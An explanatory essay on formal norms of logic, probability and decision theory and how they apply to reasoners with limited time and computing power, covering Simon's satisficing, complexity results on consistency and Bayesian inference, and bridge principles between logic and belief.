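# Formal norms of rationality and reasoners with limited minds

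## Formal norms, heuristics and the question between them

A *formal norm* is a rule from logic, probability theory or decision theory that philosophers, economists and psychologists use as a standard for belief or choice. Two examples are that beliefs should not contradict one another and that a person should choose the act with the best expected result. The norms best fit an imagined reasoner with unlimited time, memory and computing power. Real people, who have little of any of these, mostly reason by *heuristics*, rules for judging or choosing that ignore some of the available information or skip some of the computation. Since the 1950s, researchers in several fields have disagreed about how, if at all, the norms apply to people who reason this way.

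### Norms for belief and choice

Suppose someone looking for Ann knows that she is either in the museum or at the concert. A reliable friend says she is not in the museum, so the searcher concludes that she is at the concert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* uses this case to show how logic can guide belief. The searcher has followed the norm of *closure*, which is to believe what follows from one's beliefs. The norm of *consistency* rules out beliefs that cannot all be true together. A searcher who believed that Ann was in one of the two places, but disbelieved that she was in the museum and also disbelieved that she was at the concert, would violate this norm and have reason to revise their beliefs. Kant and Frege both thought that logic prescribes how people should think, and Frege classed it, like ethics, as a "normative science". But neither norm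 settles which belief the inconsistent searcher should drop, and philosophers still dispute how to get from what follows logically to what people ought to believe.

People hold many of their beliefs only to a degree. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1, and a set of credences is *coherent* when it satisfies the axioms of probability. No credence may fall below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. If the searcher is sure that Ann is at the concert, in the museum or at home, credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are coherent, but 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 are not, because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

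A further norm, *conditionalization*, covers learning. On learning E, a person's new credence in H should be the old credence in H given E:

new P(H) = P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

When the friend reports that Ann is not in the museum, the searcher divides the old credence in the concert, 0.5, by the old credence that Ann was not in the museum, 0.7. The new credence in the concert is about 0.71, and home gets the remaining 0.29. If the searcher had ruled out home from the start, the same division would have given the concert a credence of 1, which matches the conclusion of the logical inference.

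For choice, the standard norm is to maximise expected utility. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6.

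| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 for being dry but encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry and free, the walker would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 4.4. So to apply the rule, the walker needs to know the relative sizes of the gaps between the outcomes as well as their ranking.

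Part of the case for the rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. It concerns preferences among prospects, which are lists of possible results with their probabilities, such as an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. Suppose that a person can compare any two prospects and that her preferences never run in a circle. Suppose that whenever she ranks one prospect between two others, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Suppose also that if she prefers P to Q, she keeps that preference when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third prospect. Then there are utilities for the results such that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. She need not calculate anything for this to be true, because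 the theorem concerns only the pattern in her preferences and leaves open how she arrives at them.

Expected utility has rivals even among theorists who set human limits aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on those rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls it the prevailing theory but lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. These disputes are about which norm is correct, and resolving them either way would still leave the problem of limited minds.

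### The ideal agent

No real person meets these norms in full, though an *ideal agent*, a reasoner without limits of time, memory or computing power, could. Coherence alone requires *logical omniscience*, which means being certain of every logical truth and believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms for personal probabilities, showed how odd this is in a 1967 paper, where he imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. Because the digit is mathematically necessary, the person would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

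Economists have their own version of the ideal agent in *homo economicus*, who knows all the options, foresees their consequences and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one. In a 2017 interview with Andrea Polonioli, the philosopher Thomas Sturm traced the modern figure to the middle of the twentieth century, when logic descended from Frege was combined with probability theory and game theory. Theorists of the time wanted a formal, optimising account of rationality that a machine could carry out. They also wanted it to determine how finite people should judge and decide, a much more ambitious aim than describing an imaginary reasoner.

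*Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one defence of basing a theory of rationality on ideal agents, even though none exist. The defence is an analogy with physics. Introductory mechanics leaves out friction and air resistance and still shows how force, mass and acceleration are related. Similarly, a philosopher can work out the standard for an ideal agent and then judge people by how closely they approach it. A reflective adult checks more of her beliefs for consistency than a small child does, and it seems fair to call her the more rational of the two, although neither could check all of their beliefs.

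The analogy with physics is weaker than it looks. Physicists later put the friction back and regard the corrected model as an improvement, while many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. They may be right, but they need a reason other than the comparison with physics. It is also unclear what an ideal agent would be like, since one with all its information immediately available might never have to reason.

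### Simon's proposal

The most influential attempt to replace economic man came from the social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon wanted a model of a chooser with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have in the environments where they live. The classical rules, he noted, require the chooser to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know what each option will lead to, or at least how probable each result is. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He conceded that his own alternative rested on casual observation.

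Simon's main example is a man selling a house. The seller considers $15,000 an acceptable price and anything above it satisfactory, and he takes the first satisfactory offer. Simon later called this heuristic *satisficing*. It means going through the options until one reaches the *aspiration level*, the threshold for a good enough result. This level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search usually ends.

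One objection is that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once. Buyers turn up one after another, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. How well he does therefore depends on how well he sets his threshold, and in an appendix Simon worked out the best one. On any given day, it is the price the seller can expect to get if he refuses that day and sets his later thresholds in the best way. If he is certain to sell by some final day, he can calculate the thresholds backwards. The threshold for the day before is the expected price on the final day, the threshold for the day before that is the expected price from following the rule over the last two days, and so on.

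To do this, the seller needs nearly complete information about the probabilities of offers on every remaining day. A seller without that information can settle for what Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality". He starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts his price until he accepts one, without calculating any probabilities. In other settings, the saving in computation can be enormous. Simon estimated that a chess game can continue in about 10²⁴ ways over sixteen moves from a mid-game position. In two positions he tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine.

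The term *bounded rationality*, for the rationality of agents whose time, information and computing power are limited, followed in 1957. Simon's 1955 paper opens by calling for a drastic revision of economic man, but it does not reject the older standard. Simon distinguished two questions: how an organism should behave given its limits, and how it might extend its abilities so as to act more rationally "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model". He did not think the two viewpoints were opposed. He wrote that to call one procedure more rational than another, we usually have to construct a broader criterion that covers both. In the house sale, the calculation in his appendix could serve as that criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality observes that Simon's early writings, like those of the statistician I. J. Good, examined the demands of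 maximising expected utility but kept it as the standard. Good had pointed out in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort.

### Standards, descriptions and advice

To explain how a rule can be the standard even if nobody should try to follow it, the encyclopedia's entry separates three kinds of theory. A *descriptive* theory explains or predicts people's judgments and decisions. A *normative* theory specifies the standard for evaluating them. A *prescriptive* theory recommends how a particular kind of reasoner should proceed.

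Arithmetic shows how a normative standard differs from advice and from description. Peano's axioms, which build up the natural numbers from zero by repeatedly taking the next number, are the normative standard for sums. They are useless as advice to a teacher, who has to design a course around what the pupils can do. A course for children will differ from one for adults, though the right answers are the same for both. The axioms also do not describe what happens in people's heads when they add. Psychologists who study addition still rely on them, because without the standard they could not say that someone who answers "12" when asked for 1 plus 2 has joined the numerals together instead of adding them.

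The same distinction applies to choice. In the house sale, expected price can be the measure of how well a seller does, and "start high and adjust" can still be the right advice to give him, without contradiction. The sentence "people should maximise expected utility" is ambiguous because it may state a measure of success or recommend a calculation, and an argument against recommending the calculation may not be an argument against the measure.

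The comparison between expected utility theory and arithmetic has limits, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes. It is clear what the objects of arithmetic are, but some theorists apply expected utility to deliberate choices and others to behaviour that involves no deliberation. It is also unclear whether any set of axioms captures the standards for rational behaviour. Some people propose replacing expected utility, whereas nobody seriously proposes replacing Peano's axioms because children find arithmetic hard.

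### Two programmes in psychology

In psychology the argument has mainly been between two research programmes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the first, known as *heuristics-and-biases*, in the 1970s. Its researchers compare people's judgments with formal norms and report systematic departures, such as rating two claims together as more probable than one of them alone. They keep the norm as the standard and attribute the error to the heuristics that people use.

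The *fast-and-frugal* programme developed in the 1990s around the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and is named after heuristics that need little computation and little information. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) recounts the dispute as a self-declared participant, and argues mainly that formal norms have a limited scope. Savage held that expected utility theory is a norm for "small worlds", such as a lottery or roulette, where the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence of each act. The launch of a new product falls outside that scope because things may happen that nobody has thought of, so nobody can assign probabilities to all the possibilities. Chess is well defined, but no one can compute the best move. In both kinds of case, Gigerenzer argues, researchers should study *ecological rationality*, the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which people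 use it, judged by how well the heuristic performs there. By that standard, a judgment that breaks a formal norm may be a good one.

The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued in 2002 that the two camps hardly disagree. Both accept that people sometimes follow the formal norms and sometimes do not, but one camp stresses the failures and the other the successes. Gigerenzer rejects this reading, and so did Sturm in the interview with Polonioli. They have a strong point, because the camps disagree about what counts as an error, and nobody can count errors until that is settled.

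Sturm also noticed that defenders of the fast-and-frugal position state it in different ways. Sometimes they want to abolish the formal theories. Sometimes they object to one theory, or to part of one, and sometimes only to its use in a particular case, without disputing its validity. The last claim is much weaker than the first. A person can accept that nobody should calculate expected utilities before selling a house and still judge the sale by the price it could have been expected to bring. Abolition requires the further inference that, because people often should not reason by formal norms, the norms have no place in a theory of rationality. In *Formal versus Bounded Norms in the Psychology of Rationality*, Sturm (2019) rejects this inference, with qualifications.

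## Why limited agents cannot compute what the norms require

A direct argument for giving up the formal norms is that nobody can follow them:

1. The norms require certain computations, such as checking all of one's beliefs for consistency or finding the act with the highest expected utility.
2. No agent with limited time, memory and computing power can carry out these computations.
3. An agent ought to do only what it can do.
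4. So the norms do not bind limited agents.

Philosophers call the third step "ought implies can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Beth, who finds Abe trapped by a ten-ton truck. Beth cannot lift the truck, so it seems false that she ought to, though she may well have a duty to phone for help. In 1982 the philosopher Paul Thagard applied this idea to reasoning and held that principles for belief should not demand inferences beyond people's general psychological abilities. The second step is a factual claim, and results in computer science support much of it.

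### Checking beliefs for consistency

One sure way to check whether beliefs are consistent is to write out a truth table, which has a row for every way the basic sentences could be true or false. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. One sentence needs two rows, and each further sentence doubles the number, because every row splits into one where the new sentence is true and one where it is false. A table for n sentences therefore has 2ⁿ rows. A computer that checked a million rows a second would finish the table for 20 sentences in about a second, for 40 in 13 days and for 60 in about 36,000 years.

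The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used this growth in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* to argue that complete consistency is out of reach. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his calculation shows that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check 140 logically independent beliefs. The entry's figure of 1.4 tredecillion, or 1.4 × 10⁴², is the number of rows in the truth table for those beliefs. The entry describes the machine as checking pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. Some versions of the calculation use 138 beliefs, which makes little difference to the conclusion. At the same speed, 138 beliefs would take five billion years and 150 would take 20 trillion.

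People run into limits much sooner. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argued that a person has too many beliefs to list and can make inferences only from the few in short-term memory, which holds about six items. Long-term memory keeps the rest in something like separate files, and people often fail to connect beliefs from different files. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release a substance that acts against bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed one belief under laboratory contamination and the other under microbiological theory. This is a conjecture made long afterwards, but it fits the fact that the inference is easy for anyone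 who has both beliefs in mind.

The truth-table calculation shows only that one method of checking consistency is too slow. If someone's 140 beliefs are simple claims about unrelated things, we can tell without a table that they don't conflict. Showing that consistency is hard to check by any method requires complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size.

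Complexity theorists count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. Consistency is in NP because checking that a given truth-table row makes all the beliefs true is easy, even if finding such a row is hard. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that checking consistency is NP-hard. The norm of closure is no easier to follow, since a conclusion follows from a set of beliefs exactly when adding its denial makes the set inconsistent. For a logic that includes "all" and "some", no program can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

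NP-hard problems are *intractable*, meaning that the computing time of every known general method for solving them grows explosively with the size of the problem. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that a proof that P and NP are different classes would establish this. Most computer scientists believe the classes are different, largely because long efforts to find fast methods have failed. Thagard (1993), in *Computational Tractability and Conceptual Coherence*, points out another assumption, that the problems people can feasibly solve are those solvable in polynomial time. Mathematicians cannot straightforwardly prove this equivalence, because feasibility is an informal notion.

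### Working with probabilities

Coherent credences also require an agent to consider a number of combinations that doubles with each added question. Suppose a doctor has credences about n yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has particular diseases or symptoms. The doctor has to divide a total credence of 1 among 2ⁿ combinations of answers. Because the total is fixed, the last number follows from the others, so the doctor has to specify 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Three questions require 7 numbers, and 30 questions require more than a billion.

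A *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it, makes the storage manageable. For each variable, it lists probabilities only for the combinations of values of the variables that point to it. If at most three arrows point to each of the 30 variables, 30 × 8 = 240 numbers are enough. Drawing conclusions from the network is still difficult. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) states the problem as a yes-or-no question: given a network, some evidence and a threshold, is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence above the threshold? Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard if the network may have any shape.

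Exact inference in a Bayesian network is hard because the network can represent a logical formula. A fair coin stands for each of the formula's n basic sentences, and another variable stands for each "and", "or" and "not". The last of these variables, Y, is true exactly when the whole formula is true. The probability that Y is true is the number of truth-table rows that make the formula true, divided by 2ⁿ. This is above zero exactly when the formula is consistent, so a fast method for exact inference would also be a fast test of consistency. So would a fast method that is always right to within a factor of two, because it too must distinguish zero from every positive number.

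A reasoner might instead accept an error of fixed size, such as 0.1. This is easy without evidence, because the reasoner can simulate the network many times, drawing each variable after the variables that point to it, and count how often the hypothesis comes out true. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation with evidence can be NP-hard, even if the method only has to guarantee an error below some fixed number smaller than ½.

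We can show this by adding an event W that is much rarer than any single row of the truth table, such as 2n further coins all landing heads. Suppose the evidence is that Y or W is true, and we want the probability of Y given that evidence. If the formula is inconsistent, Y is impossible and the probability is 0. If even one row makes the formula true, Y is so much likelier than W that the probability is close to 1, except for very small formulas. We can therefore distinguish the two cases even with an estimate that is off by 0.4. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, so the theorem means that no known fast method is guaranteed to do noticeably better than that on every network.

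Some conditional probabilities cannot be computed by any program, however long it runs. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, constructed two variables with values between 0 and 1. A program can compute their joint distribution to any accuracy, but no program can compute the distribution of the first given the second. This is because the conditional probabilities encode the answers to the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general. The result holds even if the conditional probabilities vary smoothly with the value learned. To conditionalize in every case, an agent would therefore need powers that no computer has, even with unlimited time and memory.

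This theorem concerns continuous variables whose values the agent learns exactly. With a finite set of possibilities, a program can always compute the ratio that defines the conditional probability, though perhaps slowly. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that a program can compute the conditional probability when the observation includes independent random error with a bounded, computable density. Real measurements usually contain some random error, so the theorem is more of a problem for the idea of an ideal agent than for people who take measurements.

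### Choosing the best act

Choice raises further computational problems. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a week with 300 decisions, each between two options. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible plans for that week, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. But Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that choice can be intractable even with two acts and two possible states of the world.

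Liu's decision maker knows the utilities, the initial probabilities of the states and the process that produces a signal about the state. An investor, for example, may know how a firm's condition, accounting records, reporting choices and audit together lead to its published statement. But she has no table of how probable each statement is in each condition of the firm, so she has to work out these probabilities from the process. A fast method must choose an act in time polynomial in the length of the signal and of the description of the process, and it must work for every such process.

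Liu proves that a fast method that always finds the best act exists only when one act is at least as good as every other in every state. In that case the chooser can ignore the signal. The theorem assumes that P differs from a class called PP, which includes the problem of whether more than half the rows of a truth table make a formula true. This assumption is safer than P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP implies it. Liu's proof uses a signal that leaves the chooser's credences just to one side of the point where two acts are equally good. The answer to the truth-table problem determines which side. Two possible signals are enough for this.

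Suppose the walker with the umbrella is willing to accept less than the best expected utility. Her utilities are again 4 for being dry but encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry and free, and the probability of rain is 0.6. A complicated forecasting program issues a coded signal. If she always takes the umbrella, she gets all of the best available utility when it rains and half of it when it does not. If she always leaves it at home, the reverse is true. Either habit guarantees at least half of the best expected utility, whatever the signal. Assuming P ≠ NP, Liu proves that no fast deterministic method can guarantee a larger share after every signal.

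Suppose the walker wants only a good average over all the signals she might receive. Without any signal, her best expected utility is 4.4, from leaving the umbrella at home. With perfect information, it would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6. Ignoring the signal therefore gets her at least 4.4/5.6, or about 79%, of the best possible average. If BPP ≠ SZK, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no fast method guarantees more for every process, even if it may use random numbers and fail with some fixed probability. Computer scientists widely believe this assumption, partly because the security of several cryptosystems depends on problems in the class SZK being hard.

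These percentages depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 100 to every utility does not change the walker's preferences, but it raises the share she can guarantee after every signal from 50% to 98%. Wherever the scale starts, no fast method is sure to improve on ignoring the signal.

Approximation becomes tractable when the number of possible signals has a known polynomial bound. The chooser can then simulate the process many times for each state, count how often each signal appears, and pick the act that does best by these counts. With enough simulations, this method achieves any fixed share of the best average below 100%, with any fixed probability short of certainty. The number of simulations needed grows with the number of signals, and halving the permitted shortfall quadruples it. Liu leaves open whether a deterministic method could do the same.

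Liu's theorems concern which act follows which signal, regardless of how the person chooses the act. They therefore apply even to a person who maximises expected utility without calculating anything, a possibility that a defender of the norms might raise by citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If a person's hunches always picked the best act in a reasonable time, and a computer could simulate them efficiently, the simulation would be a fast method for solving an intractable problem. The defender's reply works for a person who happens to choose well in the cases she meets, but not for a general ability to choose well.

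### Savage's digit and logical omniscience

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π shows how logical omniscience can conflict with sensible judgment. Before the bettor computes anything, a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits seems reasonable. These credences add up to 1, but they are still incoherent, because the digit follows from the definition of π and ordinary arithmetic, and the bettor is certain of both. Coherence therefore requires a credence of 1 in the correct digit and 0 in the others. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, gives an even more extreme consequence of logical omniscience: anyone who knows Peano's axioms would know every theorem that follows from them.

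Savage's complaint was about the effort the computation takes, so it differs from the argument from inability. With a computer and enough time, the bettor may well be able to find the digit, so "ought implies can" does not excuse her. Some demands of the norms are therefore impossible to meet, while others are not worth the effort. Artemov and Kuznets (2012), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, try to bring the difficulty of reasoning into the theory by asking how hard it is to find a proof of what the agent knows. Other theorists have weakened the logic or the axioms of probability.

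More computing power would not remove every difficulty. Under one rule, an agent should disbelieve any claim that is logically inconsistent with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing 1995 work by Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte, reports that an agent that is not logically omniscient cannot follow this rule for sufficiently complicated claims, even with unlimited computing resources.

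### Whether the argument succeeds

The hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every problem of a given kind, but Liu notes that many particular signals may still be easy to interpret. The results also describe how computing time grows as problems get larger, which may matter little for a small problem. A full distribution over ten yes-or-no questions takes only 1,023 numbers, which a computer can handle immediately.

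Some large problems are easy too, if they have the right structure. Reasoners who keep to rules of the form "if A and B, then C" can check their beliefs for consistency in polynomial time. The difficulty of inference in a Bayesian network depends on its *treewidth*, a measure of how far the diagram is from a simple branching tree. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) reports that the time taken by every known exact method grows exponentially with the treewidth, so inference in a network close to a tree can be fast even with thousands of variables.

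But someone has to find the simple network, and the same paper reports that finding the best-scoring network within a limit on treewidth is NP-hard for any limit above one. A fast method exists for finding the best-scoring tree in which each variable has at most one arrow leading to it. A reasoner who uses such a tree can have coherent credences and conditionalize exactly, yet still misjudge the evidence because the tree leaves out some of the dependencies in the world. So the factual premise of the argument from inability is too strong. The theorems support the weaker claim that no limited agent can meet the norms in every situation it might face.

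Psychologists sometimes answer the hardness results by proposing that the mind only approximates Bayesian inference. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected in 2011 that approximation is generally intractable too, so anyone who proposes this still has to say which features of people's actual problems make those problems easy. Dagum and Luby's theorem supports their objection. Liu's positive result is an example of what they ask for, since it shows that approximation becomes feasible when the number of signals is small. Switching to heuristics doesn't automatically remove the problem either, because assembling a good set of heuristics can itself be intractable.

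The principle that ought implies can is also open to doubt for belief. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that a standard can apply to people who are unable to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one of their cases with Belinda, whose evidence points to her son's guilt but who is psychologically unable to assess it. Her evidence still seems to justify believing that he is guilty. Feldman and Conee add that most students cannot reach some teachers' standard for an A, and that no normal person can meet some standards of artistic excellence. These further cases are weaker, because some student can presumably get the A, and a teacher who gave an A only for a proof that 0 = 1, which nobody could produce, would be unreasonable. It is also doubtful, according to the encyclopedia, that the point carries over from belief to action.

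Belinda's case shows that a norm can be a standard for evaluating a belief without being a command to hold it. It would be harsh to blame her for failing to believe in her son's guilt, but her failure does not change what the evidence supports. Similarly, a choice can fall short of the highest expected utility even if the chooser had no way to find a better one. The argument from inability succeeds against norms that are commands, where nobody can comply, but not against norms that are only standards of evaluation. It is still unclear why anyone should care about a standard that nobody can meet.

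Even as an argument against commands, the argument from inability applies only to what an agent cannot do. A person who cannot remove every inconsistency from her beliefs can usually remove one that she has noticed. Cherniak built his view on this, and required a rational agent only to remove some inconsistencies and make some of the useful inferences open to it. Kwame Anthony Appiah worried in 1990 that such conditions are too weak to characterise an agent at all. Someone who removed a few inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays, would satisfy them. To exclude such a person, Cherniak needs to say which inferences are feasible for a given agent, and that depends on how human memory and reasoning work as well as on logic.

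## What logic tells a reasoner to believe

Someone who is able to draw an inference can still be wrong to draw it. Suppose the searcher who ruled out the museum, and so concluded that Ann was at the concert, finds the concert hall locked and dark. It would be silly to keep believing that Ann is there. Either the friend was wrong about the museum or Ann has gone somewhere else, so the searcher has to give up one of the original beliefs.

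In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) explained why logic alone cannot settle such cases. *Implication* is a relation among claims in which the truth of some guarantees the truth of another. *Inference* is a change of mind, which can remove beliefs as well as add them. Modus ponens, the rule that "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q", is about implication rather than belief, though logicians often write it as an instruction to infer q. It holds without exception, whereas Harman thought any corresponding rule for changing one's mind would have exceptions.

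### Harman's objections

The locked concert hall is an exception of the first kind Harman described. Someone who believes "p" and "if p then q" may have good grounds for rejecting q, and should then give up one of those beliefs. The philosopher John Broome added a related problem in 2000. Every claim implies itself, so if people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply, they ought to believe everything they already believe, however carelessly they formed those beliefs.

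Harman's next objection is that most consequences of a person's beliefs are not worth believing. *What is the Normative Role of Logic?* (Field, 2009) gives the example that "the earth is round" implies "either the earth is round or there are now Martian elephants in Times Square". A mind that stored all such consequences would have no room for anything useful. Harman was talking about *explicit* beliefs, the ones a person stores. Most people believe only implicitly that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, and implicit beliefs take up no space.

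The norm of consistency has exceptions too. Someone who discovers a contradiction among her beliefs may not see which one to give up, or may lack the time to decide. Harman thought she should sometimes live with the contradiction and avoid drawing inferences from it, as most people rightly do with logical paradoxes. Field's example is classical electrodynamics, which leads to absurdities when combined with accepted background assumptions. A physicist who does not know how best to repair the theory can reasonably keep thinking that each of its claims is probably right.

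Another objection is that nobody can see all the consequences of their beliefs, for the computational reasons already described. Field adds a case in which this failure seems fully rational. Before Giuseppe Peano found a continuous function that maps a line segment onto a whole square, any sensible person would have thought such a function impossible. That belief was inconsistent with set-theoretic assumptions they might have accepted.

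Harman's conclusion was tentative. He took seriously the view that logic is a body of truths, like physics but more general, with no special role in reasoning. In support of this view, people should normally avoid beliefs that cannot all be true, whether the reason is physical or logical. He found no serious objection to the view but could not quite accept it, because he felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning. His own theory was that reasoners try to make their beliefs coherent while changing as few of them as possible. Removing a contradiction makes beliefs more coherent, but it can require changing too many of them.

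### Bridge principles

Harman's objections defeat the simplest links between logic and belief, but there may be better ones. In an unpublished 2004 paper, John MacFarlane searched for them systematically. He generated 18 *bridge principles*, which link facts about logical consequence to what someone ought to believe, by varying three parts. A principle can state what a person ought to believe, may believe, or has some reason to believe, even if other reasons outweigh it. It can concern believing the conclusion or merely not disbelieving it. The "ought", "may" or "has some reason to" can apply to the conclusion alone, to the premises and the conclusion separately, or to the combination of attitudes toward them. Each principle also has a version restricted to implications the person knows about.

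The simplest is the norm of closure:

*If the premises imply C, and a person believes the premises, she ought to believe C.*

This fails in all of Harman's cases. It requires belief that Ann is in the locked hall, belief in the disjunction about elephants, and belief in theorems that nobody could prove. It also makes a contradiction worse, because in standard logic contradictory premises imply everything. Suppose we restrict it to known implications:

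*If a person knows that the premises imply C, and believes the premises, she ought to believe C.*

The revised principle doesn't require anyone to believe consequences she cannot see. But it still gives the wrong result for the person outside the concert hall, because she knows what her beliefs imply. It also still requires people to believe every trivial consequence that they know follows from their beliefs. MacFarlane also objected that the less logic people knew, the freer they would be to believe whatever they pleased. Yet people study logic partly to find out how they should revise their beliefs even now, while they are still ignorant.

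A more promising principle forbids a combination:

*If the premises imply C, a person ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving C.*

Outside the concert hall, one can comply by giving up a premise. Broome's problem disappears, because there the principle forbids only believing and disbelieving the same claim. Clutter is no longer a problem either, because disbelieving a claim means rejecting it, and someone who has never thought about elephants in Times Square has rejected nothing. However, people who rejected Peano's function before he found it still violate the principle. Restricting it to known implications would excuse them, but not the physicist who knows that her theory is inconsistent and cannot yet repair it.

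To allow for the physicist, we can weaken the "ought":

*If a person knows that the premises imply C, she has a reason not to believe the premises while disbelieving C.*

The physicist has such a reason, but a stronger reason for keeping a useful theory can outweigh it. This principle is consistent with all of Harman's cases, though perhaps because it requires so little. Someone who believes that it is raining and that the match is off if it is raining, yet firmly denies that the match is off, seems to have made a definite mistake. It would be odd to tell her only that she has a reason against her position, which other reasons might outweigh. One of MacFarlane's tests for any bridge principle is that it should make the obligation strict in simple cases.

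### The preface paradox

In 1965 David Makinson described a case in which a strict obligation to believe what one's beliefs imply looks wrong, even though the implication is obvious. A careful author has good evidence for every claim in her book. She also knows that books like hers nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. Her claims and the statement in the preface cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Harman argued more generally that a rational person who knows she is fallible should believe that some of her beliefs are false.

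Suppose the book contains 100 claims, the author has a credence of 0.99 in each, and she treats them as independent. Her credence that all of them are true should be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so her credence that the book contains a mistake should be about 0.63. With 500 such claims it would be about 0.993, and she would be surer that there is a mistake somewhere than she is of any single claim. It is hard to see why she should then believe that the whole book is true, though this follows obviously from things she believes.

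MacFarlane kept the strict "ought" and accepted that the author's obligations conflict. She ought to respect logic and she ought to be modest, but she cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accepting an irresolvable conflict of this kind should be a last resort. If logic instead gives her only a "reason" to believe, modesty can outweigh it, but some philosophers think even this weaker norm is too strong. In their view, believing each of many claims gives her no reason at all to believe that they are all true.

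The author can coherently have a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.37 in all of them together, so there is no conflict to resolve between these credences. The problem arises from describing the author as simply believing or disbelieving, because that leaves out how small doubts about each claim add up to a large doubt about the book.

### How doubts add up

A bridge principle for credences can keep track of this growth. Define a person's doubt about a claim as 1 minus her credence in it. Field's principle, which uses a result from Ernest Adams's work on probability and logic, is that in a valid argument the doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises:

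1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ))

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is never greater than the sum of each premise's probability of being false. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in each of two premises should therefore have a credence of at least 0.90 in the conclusion.

The principle is nearly as strict as MacFarlane wanted for the person who denies that the match is off. If her credence in each of her two premises is 0.99, her credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.98. She may reject the conclusion only if she becomes much less sure of a premise. But the principle sets no minimum for the book's author's credence that all 100 claims are true, because her doubts about them add up to 1.

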